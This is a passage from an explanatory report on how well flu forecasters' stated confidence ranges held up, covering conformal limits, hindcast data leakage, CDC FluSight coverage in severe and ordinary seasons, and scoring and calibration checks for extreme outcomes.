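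If we group the cities by winter, seven past winters leave 12.5% of the weight on the infinite error, however many cities there are, so a finite range can support at most 87.5% confidence. An 80% range has to contain 0.80/0.875, or about 91%, of the past city errors. A forecaster who wrongly treated all 805 city errors as exchangeable could claim up to 99.9% confidence (805/806). The correct guarantee is for a city picked at random, so it could hold even if the ranges for Chicago were usually wrong.

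These limits also assume that the forecaster didn't use the same seasons to fit the model. Using two of the seven for fitting leaves five for ranking and lowers the highest confidence to 5/6, or 83%. Some newer methods can use results from the current group (*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, 2026) or adapt during a season (*AdaptiveConformal*, 2023), but before the season starts there are no results to use.

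The guarantee also holds only on average, as Wieczorek points out. Suppose the model's largest error always comes in the largest season. A range based on seven past seasons will then contain the outcome whenever the new season stays below the record and miss it whenever the season breaks the record, even though its average coverage is exactly 87.5%.

### Leaving out pandemic years

Shaman's group left the 2008-09 and 2009-10 seasons out of its hindcasts and wrote in December 2012 that these pandemic years would need separate handling. This was reasonable, because in 2009 a new virus spread through a population with little immunity, and at an unusual time of year. Flu typically reaches US cities between November and January, according to *Human mobility and the spatial transmission of influenza in the United States*, but the 2009 pandemic reached them between August and October. Including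 the pandemic could have distorted the percentages for ordinary winters.

If pandemic years are left out, the confidence applies only to years without a pandemic and is no guide in a pandemic year. Four flu pandemics began between 1918 and 2009, or about one every 25 years. With a 4% chance of a pandemic each year, a confidence of 90% in other years could be as low as 86% over all years (0.96 × 0.90), which is a small difference.

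Leaving out a season because it was unusually large is much riskier. Laboratories can identify a new pandemic virus before winter, but nobody knows in advance that a season without one will be unusually large. Suppose a forecaster has eight past seasons and drops the largest. Applied to the remaining seven, the 1/(n + 1) formula gives a 12.5% chance that the next season will exceed them all. The true chance is 2 in 9, or 22%, because the next season will exceed those seven if it is one of the two largest of all nine, counting the dropped season and itself.

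Delphi's case is less clear-cut, because the two seasons it dropped had almost no flu. A record of four seasons gives a 20% chance of a new high, and a record of two gives 33%. Which figure applies depends on whether a winter with almost no flu could happen again.

### Hindcasts made with hindsight

Exchangeability also fails if forecasters made the past predictions under easier conditions than the new one, as often happens when they run hindcasts on corrected data. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that using revised figures instead of those available at the time may exaggerate a model's performance.

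Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, re-examined an AI-generated model whose hindcasts of COVID-19 hospitalizations in 2024-25 had scored 11% better than the CDC's combined forecast. The hindcasts used corrected data, while the CDC's forecasters had only the figures available at the time. The hindcasts and the CDC forecast scored the same when the latest figure was later revised by no more than 1%, but the hindcasts scored 31% better when it was revised by more than 25%. Bracher and Funk conclude that the corrected data explain virtually all of the advantage.

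The method was not necessarily bad, since a substantially revised version competed in real time in 2025-26 and came first for all three diseases tested. But the hindcasts made the earlier version look better than it was. Shemetov and Weber found a similar benefit when they gave one of their own flu models the corrected data, which generally made it much more accurate than all the other models.

For the Chicago forecast, the problem would have been greatest around the peak, when late test results could make flu seem to be declining. If the group's hindcasts used final figures, these false declines were missing from the data, and the hit rate for peaks that seemed to have passed would overstate real-time accuracy. The effect was probably modest, since late results had shifted the December predictions by a week at most.

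Choosing the model's settings after the fact, as Shaman and colleagues did with the scaling factor of 5, has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster tries ten settings, each with a true hit rate of 60%. If their successes are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one setting will be right in six or more of the seven winters. The forecaster would choose that setting and might report a hit rate of at least 86%. Real settings tend to succeed and fail in the same winters, so the exaggeration is smaller.

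### What a model can add

The n/(n + 1) limit applies to forecasters who assume only exchangeability, and most assume more. If a forecaster assumes that seven past errors and the new one are independent draws from the same normal distribution, a 95% range for the new error extends about 2.6 sample standard deviations either side of the average past error. Seven seasons are too few to include the rare large errors, so the forecaster relies on the assumed normal shape to estimate how likely they are.

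Higher confidence levels depend more on the shape of the error distribution. Suppose the forecaster knows the standard deviation exactly, but the errors follow a distribution with heavier tails than the normal (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). A 95% range based on the normal distribution still contains about 96% of outcomes. But a 99% range misses about 2.1% of the time, twice as often as it should, and a 99.9% range misses 1.1% of the time, eleven times as often as it should. Seven errors are too few to show which distribution is right.

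A transmission model can predict that a record outbreak will slow down as susceptible people run out, even if no past outbreak was as large. That prediction depends on the model's description of how flu spreads, on plausible values for contagiousness and immunity, and on the link between reported illness and infections, which was the weak point in 2012-13. The group also calculated its percentages from hindcasts rather than directly from the model, so the percentages still depended on seven winters.

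Forecasters can also use longer records of other measures. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) had about three years of flu hospitalization data but up to twenty years of data on flu-like illness. Twenty seasons would raise the ranking limit to 95%, but only for forecasts of flu-like illness. To apply the result to hospital admissions, a forecaster must assume the two measures behave alike. Older seasons may also be less comparable, since vaccines, testing and reporting change.

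Expert knowledge can help too, although it did little to anticipate the severe season in Pennsylvania. Some of the officials surveyed by Hoyt and colleagues cited causes, such as falling vaccination or a poor match between the vaccine and the virus, as well as past peaks. As a group, the officials gave a 3% chance to an implausibly small peak of under 200 hospitalizations, compared with the model's 21%. But they gave the actual peak slightly less probability than the model did.

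## How have stated ranges held up in later seasons, severe and ordinary?

The CDC has run a flu forecasting challenge called FluSight every season since 2013-14, except in 2020-21, when there was very little flu. Research teams submit forecasts each week, and the CDC publishes a combined forecast and later compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Severity is a likely cause of the misses if outcomes fall outside the stated ranges in severe seasons but not in ordinary ones, but something else must explain most of the misses if they happen at about the same stage every winter.

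In the severe winter of 2017-18, when teams were still forecasting flu-like illness among outpatients, the FluSight Network weighted its models by their results in earlier seasons. The weighted forecast scored better on average than every model in it, so past seasons were still a good guide to which models to trust. This doesn't show that the stated ranges held, because a forecast can outscore all the others and still have ranges that are too narrow.

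In 2021-22 the CDC changed the main target to weekly hospital admissions with confirmed flu. Mathis and colleagues explain that COVID-19 had changed how people seek care, which made figures on flu-like illness harder to interpret. Evaluations since then report coverage, which allows a direct comparison of severe and ordinary seasons.

### How the CDC scores a forecast

The CDC's main measure is the weighted interval score, which combines the accuracy of a forecast with the quality of its ranges. Redman and Mullany (2026), in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, describe how it works. It starts with a score for a single range. If a range from l to u has a stated probability of 1 − α, and the outcome is y, the score is:

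$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The first term is the width of the range, so wide ranges are penalised even when they contain the outcome. The other two terms add a penalty proportional to how far the outcome falls outside the range. For a 90% range, α is 0.1 and this penalty is 20 points for every patient above or below the range.

The weighted interval score averages this over K ranges and adds the error of the median forecast, m:

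$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

A FluSight forecast has a median and eleven ranges, the widest of which is a 98% range. Lower scores are better.

Suppose two forecasters both predict 1,000 admissions and each gives a single 90% range, one from 800 to 1,200 and the other from 500 to 1,500.

| Outcome | Score with the narrow range | Score with the wide range |
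|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 47 | 67 |
| 1,500 | 380 | 200 |

The wide range scores 20 points worse than the narrow one when the outcome is 1,100 and 180 points better when it is 1,500. If these are the only two outcomes, the wide range has the better average score when 1,500 comes up more than one time in ten. The narrow range would then contain fewer than 90% of outcomes, so forecasters whose ranges are too narrow can improve their average score by widening them.

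A model with an accurate median can score well even if its ranges are much too narrow. Lemaitre and Lessler's image-based model had the best average score of 36 models in the 2024-25 challenge, yet its 90% ranges contained only 52.6% of outcomes and its 50% ranges only 14.8%. A year earlier it ranked 24th of 27, but its 90% ranges contained 71.7% of outcomes. Lemaitre and Lessler improved the model between the two challenges, so severity is not the only difference between the two years.

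### Coverage did not follow the size of the season

Frutos and colleagues scored the combined forecast the same way for three seasons, using its predictions for the current week and the next three weeks in each state and territory. The table also includes the size of each season's national peak and the number of teams' models that qualified for evaluation. These figures come from Mathis and colleagues, the CDC, and Redman and Mullany. The baseline assumes no change from last week and sets its ranges using past week-to-week changes.

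| Season | Models evaluated | Peak weekly admissions | Average error of combined forecast | Coverage of its 95% ranges | Coverage of baseline's 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | 16 | 26,600 | 93 | 81.2% | 67.8% |
| 2023-24 | 28 | Under 25,000 | 66 | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| 2024-25 | 38 | Over 50,000 | 110 | 91.4% | 77.8% |

The first two seasons had peaks of similar size, but coverage differed by 11 percentage points. The last season's peak was more than twice as high as the one before, and coverage hardly changed. Three seasons are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't fit a simple rule that bigger seasons have worse coverage.

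The 2022-23 season was unusually early and fast. Admissions rose from roughly 1,000 a week around the start of October to 26,600 in early December, then fell by an average of 24% a week over eight weeks, to 3,000 by the end of January. Mathis and colleagues found that the combined forecast's coverage was lowest in late November, while admissions were climbing. Its 95% ranges then contained as few as 29% of outcomes one week ahead and 15% four weeks ahead.

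The combined forecast did well in much of the rest of the season. Its 95% ranges contained at least 90% of outcomes about 65% of the time, compared with 56% in the much smaller 2021-22 season. Its average coverage was still lower in 2022-23 because its bad weeks were much worse. If the good weeks averaged 95% coverage, the others must have averaged about 56%.

No individual model did much better. For the 18 forecasts that Mathis and colleagues list for 2022-23, including the combined forecast and the baseline, the 95% ranges contained between 41% and 89% of outcomes.

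In 2021-22, there was less flu and it changed more slowly. The combined forecast's 95% ranges contained 89% of outcomes one week ahead and 83% four weeks ahead. In the worst week at each lead time, they contained 75% and 62%. The ranges were somewhat too narrow even in this small season.

Although 2022-23 was an ordinary winter by longer standards, it resembled a severe season in being far outside the forecasters' main record of flu admissions. Hospitals had been required to report these admissions only since February 2022, so that record was the small season before. It is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the speed of the rise and how much to the lack of comparable data, because both problems were most serious in the same weeks.

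### The severe season of 2024-25

The 2024-25 flu season was severe. *Influenza-Associated Hospitalizations During a High Severity Season*, by O'Halloran, Habeck and colleagues, reports 127.1 hospitalizations per 100,000 people in a network of hospitals in 14 states. The median for earlier seasons since 2010-11 was 62.0, and the previous high was 102.9, in 2017-18. The shares of patients who needed intensive care (16.8%) or ventilators were within the range of recent seasons. O'Halloran and colleagues conclude that hospitalizations were high probably because more people caught flu, rather than because the illness was unusually serious.

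How far the season exceeded past seasons depends on which dataset a forecaster used. In the 14-state network, the hospitalization rate was about 24% above the old high. In the national data that FluSight teams forecast, weekly admissions peaked at over 50,000, while neither of the previous two seasons had reached 30,000.

Two evaluations of the combined forecast seem to disagree about this season. Frutos and colleagues found that its 95% ranges did almost as well as the year before, while Lemaitre and Lessler found that coverage of its 90% ranges fell by ten percentage points. The most likely reason is that they scored different weeks. Frutos and colleagues left out the first six weeks of each season because they were comparing several ways of combining the models, some of which needed six weeks of past results. In 2023-24, those weeks fell in October and November, when there was still fairly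 little flu. In 2024-25, the teams didn't start until late November, so the missing weeks ran through December, when flu was rising in most states.

A calculation supports this explanation. If errors are normally distributed, 95% ranges that contain 92.1% of outcomes correspond to 90% ranges that contain about 86%, which matches Lemaitre and Lessler's result for 2023-24. For 2024-25, the same conversion turns 91.4% into about 85%, nine points more than the 76% they found. The two papers also nearly agree on the share of outcomes inside the 50% ranges for 2023-24 (51% and 50%), but not for 2024-25 (61% and 50%).

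If the six missing weeks explain the whole gap, the 90% ranges contained only about 45% of outcomes in those weeks. This figure is rough because the two papers' scores may also cover different spring weeks, but it suggests that the combined forecast did badly during the rise and recovered by January, before admissions peaked in early February.

Delphi found that most individual models had 95% ranges that were too narrow, though their 50% ranges were closer to the right width. A model can have about the right coverage in the middle of its distribution and still underestimate the chance of an extreme outcome, which a hospital needs to know when planning for the worst case.

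Delphi also divided each state's season into a rise, a peak and a decline. The peak ran from the first week to the last week in which admissions were at least half their maximum. In the median state, it lasted from 4 January to 1 March. Scores during the peak were about twice as bad as during the rise or the decline.

The score may have doubled in the peak phase only because there were more patients. Weekly admissions were mostly above half their maximum in the peak phase and below half outside it. Forecast errors grow almost in proportion to the size of an outbreak, so a typical error should be at least twice as large in the peak phase even if the forecasts are equally good in percentage terms. Delphi would need to compare coverage between the phases to show that the ranges became less reliable.

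Delphi and other teams predicted the downturn too early, and Redman and Mullany's account of the season suggests why. National admissions peaked on 5 December in 2022 and 30 December in 2023, but not until 8 February in 2025, several weeks after an earlier peak. A model trained on the 2022 and 2023 winters would predict a decline in January. This error is partly about timing, so a mild season with a late peak could also cause it.

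### Past seasons helped some forecasts and hurt others

Redman and Mullany's own model made little use of past seasons and instead extended the pattern of change over recent weeks into the future. In the first five weeks of 2024-25, it did better than Delphi's submitted forecasts, which showed a modest rise followed by a fall. From January until late February, it did much worse, because it kept predicting further growth and greatly overestimated the peak. Over the whole season, it scored worse than the baseline.

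After the season, Redman and Mullany tested a simple correction, capping every forecast at the highest number of admissions the state or country had seen in the previous two seasons. The average score for the states improved from 191 to 143, better than the baseline's 163 but worse than the 109 for Delphi's submission.

The cap kept national forecasts below 30,000 admissions a week, but admissions peaked above 50,000, so no national range could contain the peak. The score still improved because the cap removed some enormous overestimates. This is another case where a better score doesn't mean more reliable ranges.

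Some of Delphi's models relied much more heavily on past seasons. One based its whole forecast on past levels at the same time of year, combining data from all the states. It was very inaccurate, but its 90% ranges contained 90% of outcomes. Pooling the states probably made its ranges wide enough to include even a season this severe. Delphi's submitted forecasts came within five percentage points of the right coverage and were much more accurate than that model's.

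However, Delphi achieved that result while revising its method during the season. According to Shemetov and Weber, Delphi began in November with a plain average of three simple models and switched to a weighted blend a week later. In December it added a model trained on the same part of earlier seasons, and in January another that used emergency department visits. A team that had kept its November model all winter might have had worse coverage.

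Models' recent results also went out of date quickly. Frutos and colleagues tested combined forecasts that gave more weight to models that had done well in the past two, four or six weeks. In both earlier seasons, a weighted median based on six weeks beat the ordinary combined forecast. In 2024-25, it did 8% worse than the ordinary forecast nationally and 1% worse for the states, while a weighted median based on two weeks did better than the ordinary forecast. They suggest that the season's several peaks and rapid changes may partly explain this, since a model that had done well in early December could be a poor choice in January.

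### Two ordinary seasons with the same problem

The CDC rated the 2023-24 season as moderate, and its size and timing were within the range seen before the pandemic. Even so, only nine models (roughly 30%), including the combined forecast, had 95% ranges that contained more than 90% of outcomes.

Only one of the 28 teams' models scored better than the combined forecast on a scale that compares percentage errors. But the combined forecast's 50% ranges still missed the rise in November and the decline in January. Coverage across the models was lowest in the week ending 30 December, when admissions peaked.

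The 2025-26 season is a useful comparison because it was large but not a record. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) rates the season moderate on preliminary data, although weekly admissions passed 40,000, well above the peaks of 2022-23 and 2023-24 but below that of 2024-25. By then, forecasters had a severe season in their data and should have known that numbers this high were possible.

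The combined forecast ranked 7th of 39 models but did not predict the increase in late December or the decrease in mid-January. The national 50% ranges still missed, and this time the 95% ranges did too. Only 12 models beat the baseline in every state.

Admissions rose faster in 2025-26, which may explain why the misses were worse than in 2023-24. In 2023-24, admissions started rising in early November and peaked at under 25,000 about eight weeks later. In 2025-26, they started rising in mid-November and passed 40,000 about six weeks later. Having seen a higher peak doesn't help a forecaster much in predicting admissions two weeks ahead.

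### Other countries and another disease

Forecasters in Germany had similar trouble in the winter of 2024-25. Schienle (2026) evaluates eight models that predicted doctor visits for acute respiratory infections and hospitalizations for severe ones. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and most models beat simple benchmarks, but many predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For hospitalizations, they put the turning point in late January, but it came in mid-February. A hospital manager who relied on the average coverage could have started reducing staff two or three weeks too soon.

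*Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* describes forecasts for the next 14 days, with 90% ranges that often contained close to 90% of outcomes. For flu, coverage was usually higher, but it dropped in mid-November because admissions rose earlier than expected. The epidemic had barely begun by then, so its height could not have caused the drop.

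Delphi evaluated forecasts of state hospital admissions for flu and COVID-19 in the United States on the same 26 dates between November 2024 and May 2025. COVID-19 had a mild season, with a muted winter in many states and no real winter wave in some. Coverage was better for COVID-19 than for flu, but the teams' 95% ranges were still too narrow on the whole. Delphi's own COVID-19 ranges were an exception, with coverage within a percentage point of the target.

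Past seasons can also mislead forecasters when the current season is much milder than usual. Shemetov and Weber report that Delphi's first COVID-19 forecasts relied too simply on levels from earlier winters and greatly overestimated admissions in states that had no wave. This error is less serious for hospitals than underestimating a severe season.

Some forecast ranges have been wide enough. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, the 95% ranges for COVID-19 contained 99.5% of case counts and 97.7% of hospitalizations up to 28 days ahead, though a few rounds of forecasts were consistently too high or too low.

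### How much is due to severity?

Coverage varied far more within seasons than between them. In 2022-23, the combined forecast's one-week-ahead 95% ranges contained every outcome in its best weeks and 29% in its worst. Coverage over whole seasons in the table above differed by at most 11 percentage points. A hospital deciding how far to trust a range should consider first whether admissions are changing quickly, then how severe the season is.

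The baseline is better than the combined forecast for comparing seasons, because its method stayed the same while teams changed their models and new teams joined. Admissions fall outside its ranges when they change more from one week to the next than they usually have. Its coverage fell by about eight percentage points from 2023-24 to 2024-25, so the severe season was harder to forecast. The 2022-23 season was even harder, although its peak was about half as high as in 2024-25.

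The combined forecast's coverage fell by one to ten percentage points between those two seasons, depending on the evaluation. That is a reasonable estimate of the drop in a severe season, but it isn't the effect of severity alone. The 2024-25 season also peaked late and had more than one peak, and either could have caused misses in a milder winter. It is also the only season in the national admissions data rated high severity, so there is no other such season to compare it with.

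Severity and rapid change are also hard to separate in principle, because an epidemic has to climb further to reach a higher peak. If admissions grow by 30% a week, reaching a peak twice as high takes another 2.6 weeks. To reach it in the same number of weeks, admissions have to grow faster. Either way, forecasters face more of the rapid change during which their ranges fail every year. This may explain most of the additional failures in a severe season, with ranges no less reliable at a given rate of change than in an ordinary winter. Testing that would require coverage figures for one unchanged model from several severe and several ordinary seasons, sorted by how fast admissions were changing.

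## Does a miss in a severe season show that the stated confidence was wrong?

A single miss is very little evidence that the stated confidence was wrong, and even frequent misses in the worst seasons can come from perfectly calibrated forecasts. A season usually ends up among the worst partly because it was worse than the evidence suggested beforehand. Selecting the worst seasons afterwards therefore also selects many of the forecasts that were too low.

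*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how, if people check forecasts only after a disaster, careful forecasters look incompetent and those who always predict disaster look wise. One of its examples is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in 2012 after a trial over the failure to warn the public, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them three years later.

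### How a calibrated forecaster misses 40% of the worst outcomes

Suppose each outcome is the sum of a part the forecaster knows and a surprise. For flu, the known part could be the peak that the data so far point to, and the surprise could be how much later events raise or lower it. The two parts are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecaster's 90% range extends 1.645 either side of the known part, so it contains the outcome whenever the surprise is between −1.645 and 1.645, which happens 90% of the time whether the known part is high or low.

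To find the coverage for the highest 5% of outcomes:

1. The variance of the outcomes is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is 1.414. The top 5% are those above 1.645 × 1.414, or 2.33.
2. The known part and the surprise vary equally, so on average each contributes half of any given outcome y. Among cases with outcome y, the surprise is normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, which is a standard deviation of 0.707.
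3. The range contains a high outcome if the surprise is at most 1.645. With Φ(x) as the probability that a standard normal variable is at or below x, the chance of this is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.645 - y/2}{0.707}\right)$$

4. This gives 75% for an outcome of 2.33, 58% for an outcome of 3 and 31% for an outcome of 4. The average over all outcomes above 2.33, weighted by how common they are, is about 60%.

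In 1,000 forecasts, about 50 outcomes fall above the range and 50 below it. About 20 of the 50 high misses are among the 50 highest outcomes, and the forecaster made no mistake in any of them.

The table compares this forecaster with two others. One ignores the known part and always gives −2.33 to 2.33, the range that contained 90% of past outcomes. The other, an alarmist, uses the known part but adds 1.5 to both ends of every range.

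| Forecaster | Coverage of all outcomes | Coverage of the highest 5% of outcomes | Coverage when the known part is in its highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the known part | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Uses only the record | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Alarmist | 56% | 97% | 56% |

The alarmist is easily the best of the three when judged only on the worst outcomes. Lerch and colleagues found the same in a similar simulation, in which an "extremist" added 2.5 to every forecast. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times that of a perfect forecaster over all cases (6.96 against 0.67), but lower for the top 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12). They also cite Denrell and Fang, who found that among economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal*, those who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

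The same selection makes forecasts look further off the more extreme the outcome is. In the example, outcomes of 2 had an average forecast of 1, and outcomes of 4 had an average forecast of 2, so the shortfall doubled. An earlier study found this pattern in AI weather models, which underestimated record heat, cold and wind by more when the record was broken by a larger margin. The study took this as a sign that the models could not predict beyond their training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average outcome would fall further short as outcomes became more extreme.

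The effect is smaller when the outcome is more predictable. If the known part has a variance of 9 instead of 1, the intervals cover about 84% of the highest 5% of outcomes rather than 60%. Next week's hospital admissions depend heavily on this week's, so selection should distort short-range forecasts much less than forecasts of the peak made in November. Selection therefore can't easily explain very low coverage one week ahead.

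### Sorting forecasts by what the forecaster knew

The last column of the table avoids the problem because its cases are sorted by information available before the outcome. There, the first forecaster's coverage is 90%, as it should be. The forecaster who relies on the record covers only 60%, and this time the shortfall is a real fault, because the forecaster ignored signs of a high outcome.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses supermarket sales to explain the difference between grouping items by how many sold and grouping them by their forecast. Among items that sold none on a given day, every forecast of average sales was above zero and therefore too high, however good the forecaster. If we instead group all the items with forecast average sales of five, their actual sales should average five.

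Forecasters can group outbreak forecasts by the latest number of admissions, growth over the past two weeks or the calendar week. Grouping them by the season's final size or the number of weeks left until the peak would be unfair, because nobody knows those when the forecast is made. For severe seasons, one useful group is the forecasts made after admissions have passed the old record. Everyone can see when this has happened, so it is reasonable to demand calibration within that group.

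By this standard, some of the evidence from later flu seasons is weaker than it looks. Low coverage in the week when admissions peaked is partly a result of selection, since the peak week is by definition higher than the weeks around it. Selection also affects comparisons between severe and ordinary seasons. Coverage of the CDC's combined forecast fell by up to ten percentage points in 2024-25, but some of that drop could have occurred even if the forecast was calibrated.

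Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, apply this kind of sorting to weather forecasts. They rank each outcome among the runs of its ensemble. If the forecasts are reliable, all ranks should be equally common within each group as well as overall. They suggest forming the groups using earlier observations or a separate forecast made at the same time.

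Sorting by the ensemble's own average is less safe. The runs in a small ensemble may all come out somewhat high by chance, and the outcome will then tend to rank low among them. A group of high forecasts will contain a disproportionate share of these cases. Bellier, Zin and Bontron (2017), in *Sample Stratification in Verification of Ensemble Forecasts of Continuous Scalar Variables*, recommend sorting by forecast rather than by outcome when checking calibration, but suggest a graphical test for such artefacts.

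### Scores that give extra weight to high outcomes

A hospital may still care most about accuracy when illness is high. But scoring only the weeks when admissions were high encourages dishonesty. Lerch and colleagues show that forecasters then do best by stating probabilities as if high admissions were certain.

Suppose admissions exceed 30,000 in one week out of ten. An honest forecaster always gives this a 10% chance, and an alarmist always gives it 60%. We can score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if admissions exceed 30,000 and 0 if they don't. Lower scores are better.

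| Weeks scored | Honest forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Only those above 30,000 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| All weeks | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Scoring all the weeks keeps the attention on high admissions, because the question is still about 30,000, but it also counts the alarmist's false alarms. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score does this for every level above a chosen threshold r and adds up the results:

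$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_r^{\infty}\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the actual outcome y was at or below z and 0 otherwise. This is a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they believe. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with the threshold at the start of the top 5%, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

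The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of real models. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. For forecasts four quarters ahead, a model that let volatility change over time scored best overall. When they scored only the quarters with very low growth, a simpler model with fixed volatility and generally wider ranges scored better. Under the threshold-weighted score, the time-varying model again scored better than the simpler one and was roughly level with a third model.

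A good threshold-weighted score doesn't guarantee good forecasts of the extremes that happen. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared AI weather systems with a leading physics-based one on local heat records in 2022. For forecasts made two days ahead, the AI system WeatherNext 2 had a threshold-weighted score 20.8% better than the physics-based system's. About 99% of the improvement came from cases where no record was broken, because WeatherNext 2 raised fewer false alarms. When a record was broken, its ordinary score was 3.1% worse than the physics-based system's.

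These scores are also unreliable at levels that outcomes rarely reach. If the threshold is higher than every outcome in the sample, the forecaster who gives the lowest probability of passing it gets the best score. If we had scored FluSight forecasts from 2022-23 and 2023-24 with a threshold of 50,000 national admissions a week, a forecaster who ruled out such numbers would have scored best, but admissions passed 50,000 the next winter.

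Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) point out a more basic limit in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, which is that no proper score can reliably tell the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. They propose checking calibration at high levels directly, in two parts. The first compares how often outcomes passed a high threshold with how often the forecasts implied they would. If 200 forecasts gave an average 5% chance of passing the threshold, we expect about 10 outcomes to pass it, and 25 would suggest that the probabilities were too low.

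The other part measures how far outcomes went beyond the threshold. Suppose a forecast gave a 20% chance to a flu peak above 5% of doctor visits and a 1% chance to one above 7%. If the peak is 7%, then 19 of those 20 percentage points were at or below the outcome, so the value is 0.95. Over many cases that pass the threshold, the values should spread evenly from 0 to 1, like ordinary PIT values. This check can use extreme outcomes alone because it also restricts the forecast to the range above the threshold. Allen and colleagues recommend doing both parts separately for each group of forecasts made with similar information.

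### When bad luck is a poor excuse

A 90% range should sometimes miss, severe seasons should contain more of the high misses, and errors in many places may have one cause. If 50 states always missed together, calibrated 90% ranges would miss in all 50 states in one week out of ten. The number of states that miss in one bad week is therefore poor evidence of overconfidence. However, forecasters could misuse these points to excuse any failure.

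Misses that continue over time are harder to excuse. Suppose a forecaster predicts admissions three weeks ahead. Forecasts for neighbouring weeks may miss for the same reason, because the forecaster made the later ones before seeing the results of the earlier ones. But when making a new forecast, the forecaster knows how those for the current week and earlier turned out. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue use this to show that if forecasts are reliable given everything known at the time, the ranks of outcomes at least one lead time apart are uncorrelated. Delays and revisions in flu data would somewhat lengthen the gap required.

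With calibrated 90% ranges, an outcome lands above the range 5% of the time. If three particular forecasts are spaced so that each is made after the previous outcome is known, the chance that all three outcomes land above their ranges is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A season with 25 possible starting weeks has at most about a 0.3% chance of containing such a run. A run like this would be strong evidence that the forecaster was overconfident that season, although the 90% could still be right on average over many seasons. If the same thing happens in other winters when admissions have been growing at a similar rate, bad luck becomes an even less likely explanation.

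The number of cities that missed in 2012-13 doesn't by itself show whether the stated confidence was wrong. If the forecasts for all eleven cities had been bound to succeed or fail together, well-calibrated forecasts with 80% confidence would all have failed one time in five. But Shaman and colleagues kept predicting early peaks after new data had contradicted their previous predictions. On 11 January, they could already tell that many of that day's forecasts with the scaling factor of 5 were off by more than a week, so it was clear before the season ended that 90-99% was too high for Chicago.

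The poor results for forecasts that the peak had passed are also fair evidence, because those forecasts are grouped by what the model predicted. Shaman and colleagues found that accuracy was lower where the seasonal total of ILI+ was higher, but this is weaker evidence. Where flu kept spreading after its predicted peak, the total grew and the prediction failed, so some link could appear even if the stated confidence had been right.

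## Which checks can reveal the mismatch, before and during a season?

By 11 January 2013, Shaman's group could tell from its own failed forecasts that its confidence percentages were too high. It could have found part of the problem in November using only data from past seasons, and more of it in December by scoring its forecasts as new data came in.

### Pretending the worst winter hasn't happened

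The most direct check before a season is to build the table of percentages from the milder winters, apply it to the worst one, and compare stated confidence with the hit rate at each lead time. The forecaster should also choose the model's settings using only the milder winters, because a scaling factor chosen with data from the worst winter would make the test easier than a real record season.

Suppose forecasts with 80% confidence were right 79% of the time in the milder winters and 45% of the time in the worst. That drop is a warning that the stated confidence may be too high in a severe season. It is more serious for forecasts made one week ahead than for long-range forecasts of the peak, because even a calibrated forecaster's long-range peak forecasts do worse in seasons selected for their size.

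One winter also gives few independent results. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) warns that even a perfect model can look overconfident in a small sample. A calibrated forecaster who issues 20 independent 90% ranges has a 13% chance of missing on four or more, which would put coverage at 80% or lower.

The test also covers only the step from the second-worst winter to the worst. If the worst was 20% larger than any other, a good result gives little reassurance about a season twice as large. Forecasters can learn a bit more from a short record by holding out the two worst winters, then the three worst, and checking whether coverage drops as the gap between training and test seasons widens. But they will soon run out of severe winters, because the CDC has rated only four seasons since 2003-04 as high severity.

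### Sorting the hindcasts by level and phase

Forecasters can also plot coverage for all past winters against something they knew at the time, such as admissions at the end of November or growth over the past two weeks. If coverage falls steadily from the quietest starts to the busiest, it will probably be even lower in a season with a busier start than any on record. The plot can't confirm this because it has no data beyond the busiest past start.

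PIT values also show the direction of the errors. In this invented example, a cautious model always predicts too little change. The table shows how many of its PIT values fall in each fifth of the scale.

| PIT value | Flu rising | Flu falling | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-0.2 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 0.2-0.4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.4-0.6 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.6-0.8 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.8-1 | 12 | 4 | 16 |

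While flu was rising, 30% of outcomes landed in the top fifth of the forecast distribution instead of 20%. The model still looks calibrated because the last column is perfectly even. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes the same problem for a weather forecaster whose bias changes direction halfway through the year.

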